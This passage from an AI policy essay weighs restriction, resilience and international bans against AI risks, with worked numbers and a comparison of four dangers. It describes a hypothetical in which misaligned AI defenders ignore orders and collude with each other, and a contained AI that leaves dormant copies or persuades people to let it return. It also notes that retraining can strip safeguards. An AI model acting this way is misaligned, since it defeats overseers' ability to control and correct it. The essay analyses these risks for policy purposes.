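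Whether defenders have a few months or a year could matter a great deal. Suppose they repair a fifth of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. After three months, 51 percent would still be vulnerable, after six months 26 percent, and after 12 months about 7 percent. Restrictions that extended a three-month buffer to six months would therefore roughly halve the number still vulnerable at the end of it. Defenders could achieve the same result in three months by working twice as fast. Restriction and resilience reinforce each other, but the extra months help only if defenders use them to make repairs.

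Developers may be able to lengthen the buffer before one dangerous skill becomes widely available without keeping a whole model closed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI reported that its open-weight models stayed below its high-capability thresholds even after it deliberately retrained them for harm. But other research has shown that people can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, and the *International AI Safety Report* considers it uncertain how well such protections work in practice.

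A common way to judge an open release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing models. A developer can often say truthfully that a new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. But if each release increases the total risk by 10 percent, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. A regulator who approves each release on its own may never get the chance to reject the combined increase.

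A more serious limit is that the buffer protects people only from those who obtain a capability later. It gives no warning of what the first developer or model may do. For example, the lag of open-weight models made no difference to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models. A buffer could also end early if someone stole a closed model. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, but AI companies' data centres may be unable to keep out the most sophisticated attackers.

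### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technology faster. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he called this position "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralized". It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on avoiding central control. He prefers defences that give no one power over the people they protect, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

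AI has already helped with some of this work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. DARPA is funding a project to translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

The same tools can help attackers. An attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as the tool finds it, but a defender has to write a fix and persuade everyone to install it. A large software company can do this quickly, but a small hospital may take months. The balance also differs between fields. The report cites a study that found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A government that wants to accelerate defence therefore has to choose particular projects, and it may sometimes misjudge which side a project will help.

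A resilience policy that relies on AI for defence fails if the defenders cannot trust their own AI. The AI Futures Project imagines the United States and China each relying on a misaligned AI for protection against the other. The two systems ignore their orders and make a deal with each other. Defence might still be possible if only some AI systems were misaligned, but the group worries that alignment may be so hard that they all will be, which would be an extreme common-cause failure.

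### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no defence would work against a superintelligent AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue for an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, reached a similar conclusion when a survey asked him how people could build resilience for an age of AI. Krueger (2026) replied that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless people change course, and thinks humanity could then be more likely than not to lose all power and die out. He wrote that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, because he thinks other measures cannot reduce the risk to an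 acceptable level.

Krueger is right that nobody recovers from extinction, but some resilience measures could make extinction less likely. Suppose the risk is 50 percent without a ban and 5 percent with one, and a campaign for a ban has a 30 percent chance of success. The campaign reduces the overall risk to 36.5 percent. If resilience measures would cut the remaining risk by a fifth, they would reduce it to 40 percent without the campaign and to about 29 percent with it. With these invented figures, the campaign reduces the risk more than the resilience measures do, but doing both reduces it the most.

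That could change if resilience made people complacent. In the example, resilience measures would do more harm than good only if they reduced the campaign's chance of success from 30 percent to below about 10 percent. Nobody knows how large the reduction would be. If resilience were less effective against extinction, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) explains how resilience might help against an AI that nobody controls. He separates cases in which people could regain control, but only through extreme sacrifice, from cases in which they never could. Plans for recovery are useless in the second kind of case. But he thinks engineers could make some of those cases recoverable by building infrastructure with physical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around, such as power stations that people can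 always shut down by hand.

Society also has to survive the shutdown. Officials may hesitate to switch off data centres or power stations if this would cut off food and medicine, and Gruetzemacher argues that they would be more willing if they knew the harm would be manageable. Resilience would then make it easier to stop a dangerous system. Nobody has tested his proposed framework in a real emergency, and he warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies behind or persuade people to let it return.

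A ban would also need enforcement almost everywhere. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips, and their supply chain is highly concentrated. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives governments a place to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Their argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against one meant to last until researchers know how to control more powerful systems, though nobody knows how long that would take.

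### Four dangers compared

The best policy depends on the danger, as a comparison of four of them shows.

| Danger | What prevention requires | What recovery could do | How much time there is | What would be irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Repairing flaws before attackers find them, and briefly limiting access to the most capable models | Isolate infected machines, run essential services on backups and rebuild from offline copies | From a few months to about a year before open-weight models catch up | Deaths, leaked secrets and data without a backup |
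| Engineered pathogens | Screening DNA orders, controlling materials and equipment, and limiting the most dangerous model abilities | Detect an outbreak early, quarantine people, and supply vaccines and drugs | The same lag, plus the time an attacker needs for laboratory work | Deaths, and perhaps a disease that never disappears |
| Loss of control | Making sure no developer builds a system that people cannot control | Contain the system and restore services, if people can regain control | Perhaps none, since the first such model may be the dangerous one | Possibly human extinction or a permanent loss of human control |
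| Concentrated power | Limiting how much control over AI any one company or government has | Let courts, voters or rivals reverse it while they still have the power to do so | Unknown, since it may happen gradually | A regime that uses AI to make its rule permanent |

The case for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks, because many organizations already know how to restore their systems and most attacks leave enough working to do so. A pathogen can spread while doctors are still trying to identify it, so prevention deserves a larger share of the effort there. But an attacker who has learned from an AI how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, so screening can stop them even if every restriction on AI models has failed.

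Loss of control is the hardest case for resilience, for the reasons Krueger gives. People also disagree most about its probability, so one government could support a ban and another reject it after reading the same table. Concentrated power is a different problem because measures against the other dangers can make it worse. A central authority that can stop every dangerous model could also abuse its power. Wide access to models makes such an authority less likely, but it also helps someone planning an attack with a pathogen.

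### How little is known about resilience measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups resilience measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. An organization facing a cyberattack, for example, might resist it by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb it by isolating the infected part of its network, recover from it using offline backups, and adapt by reporting what happened so others can learn from it.

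The report calls these efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little evidence of how well most of the measures work against AI harms. Evidence from other disasters is more encouraging, but it also shows gaps that planners may miss. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

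Spending on resilience is also small compared with spending on AI. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic effects. OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that pledge covers.

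Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, attributes the shortage to how costs and benefits are divided. Suppose a shared warning system would cost $20 million and save each of 50 organizations $1 million. The total saving of $50 million would justify building it, but no organization would spend $20 million to save itself $1 million. Each would also prefer to let the others pay. Companies have another reason to hold back, because publishing exactly when they would stop a model reduces their freedom to decide later.

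One proposal is a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would trigger it. People could then use the registry to find plans that conflict or leave something out. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

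A registry might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face work together once they knew they were dealing with the same attack. It would have done less to shorten the nine days OpenAI took to make the connection, because emergency plans are of little use until somebody notices the emergency.

Mengesha writes that prevention "continues to dominate expected-value calculations for existential risk", and he does not claim that resilience should replace it. He asks where the next unit of effort would do the most good. His argument is therefore compatible with Krueger's view that preventing extinction comes first, but not with Krueger's claim that other efforts are meaningless. A government could spend most of its money on prevention and still spend too little on response.

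To decide where to spend money on resilience, a government needs to know how resilient its society already is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what helps immediately after a shock, such as stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity includes longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists and screening DNA orders.

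A trial of the framework on Australia found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices across government. The trial did not include an overall score. Without a standard of adequate resilience or results from other countries, it could not show whether Australia was resilient enough. Many of its sources were international rankings, in which a high position may mean only that other countries are worse.

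The choice of indicators is also uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from the number of people there who use GitHub, a site for sharing code, although most programmers are not security specialists. For biological risks, they found the Global Health Security Index useful. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States as the best-prepared country, a few months before the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more than a million people there. This shows why researchers need to compare indicators with what happens in real emergencies, although one country's experience does not discredit the whole index. Researchers could start by checking whether places that score well on the cyber indicators recovered faster from the CrowdStrike outage.

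### Resilience as an excuse

A company that wants to release a risky model can promise that society will adapt. Simons and colleagues support resilience but warn that it could become an empty buzzword. They write that technology companies have used the term in publicity and to argue against regulation. The term can make the spread of AI seem inevitable and pass responsibility to people who had no say in it.

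Kapoor and Narayanan, who make some of the best arguments for resilience, list as an advantage that it "does not impose costs on AI companies". But if the companies do not pay for stronger defences at schools, hospitals and power grids, taxpayers and the organizations at risk will have to. That may be fair for defences that would be useful anyway, as many would be against ordinary criminals, but it is harder to justify when one company's release creates the need for them.

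Simons and colleagues would judge a company by how it affects society's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability rises as more people come to depend on the company's AI agents. The company can add to coping capacity by giving customers tools that detect failures quickly, and to adaptive capacity by publishing its failures so that others can avoid them. They tried this approach on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents show what a company promises more reliably than what it does, so an assessor would also need to test the tools and check the incident records.

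A government could go further and make some releases conditional on resilience. For instance, before releasing a model that is much better at finding software flaws, a company might have to give defenders early access and show that the operators of essential services had repaired the worst flaws. This would guarantee an adaptation buffer instead of leaving its length to chance. But the release date would then depend on the slowest operators, and a rival in another country could release a similar model first. Making companies liable for harm would avoid this delay, but liability works badly when nobody can prove which model an attacker used or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

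### Restriction as a source of power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restriction is also dangerous, because licences and bans on open-weight models would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. If thousands of applications then relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as predictions of AI catastrophe.

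The AI Futures Project replies that the same standard would rule out many policies that Narayanan and Kapoor support, since people also disagree about whether AI worsens discrimination or erodes social trust. It denies wanting to ban open-weight models while leaving large companies alone. It expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, so it would focus on them and on treaties. A treaty that slowed the leading companies would reduce their lead and could help open-weight developers.

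Whether a restriction concentrates power depends on whom it binds. A licence that only three companies can afford protects them from competition, whereas a limit on the largest training runs mainly constrains the companies that are already ahead. But someone has to enforce the limit, and the enforcer may gain the power that the companies lose. The AI Futures Project points out that central control can be useful in an emergency. Its example is a government tightening financial sanctions on terrorists, which would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Having only a few banks would also make it easier for a government to cut off its critics.

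Both sides support transparency requirements, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". These measures would help people find out how dangerous AI systems are and whether companies keep their promises, but they would not settle whether to release a particular model while it is still unclear how dangerous it is.

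A needless restriction on AI is easier to correct than the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because a legislature can lift the restriction the next year but nobody can recall the model. This is a reason to delay a release when the possible harm is severe and a short wait would reveal more about it. The reason weakens the longer a restriction lasts, because the agencies that enforce it and the companies that profit from it may become strong enough to keep it in place.
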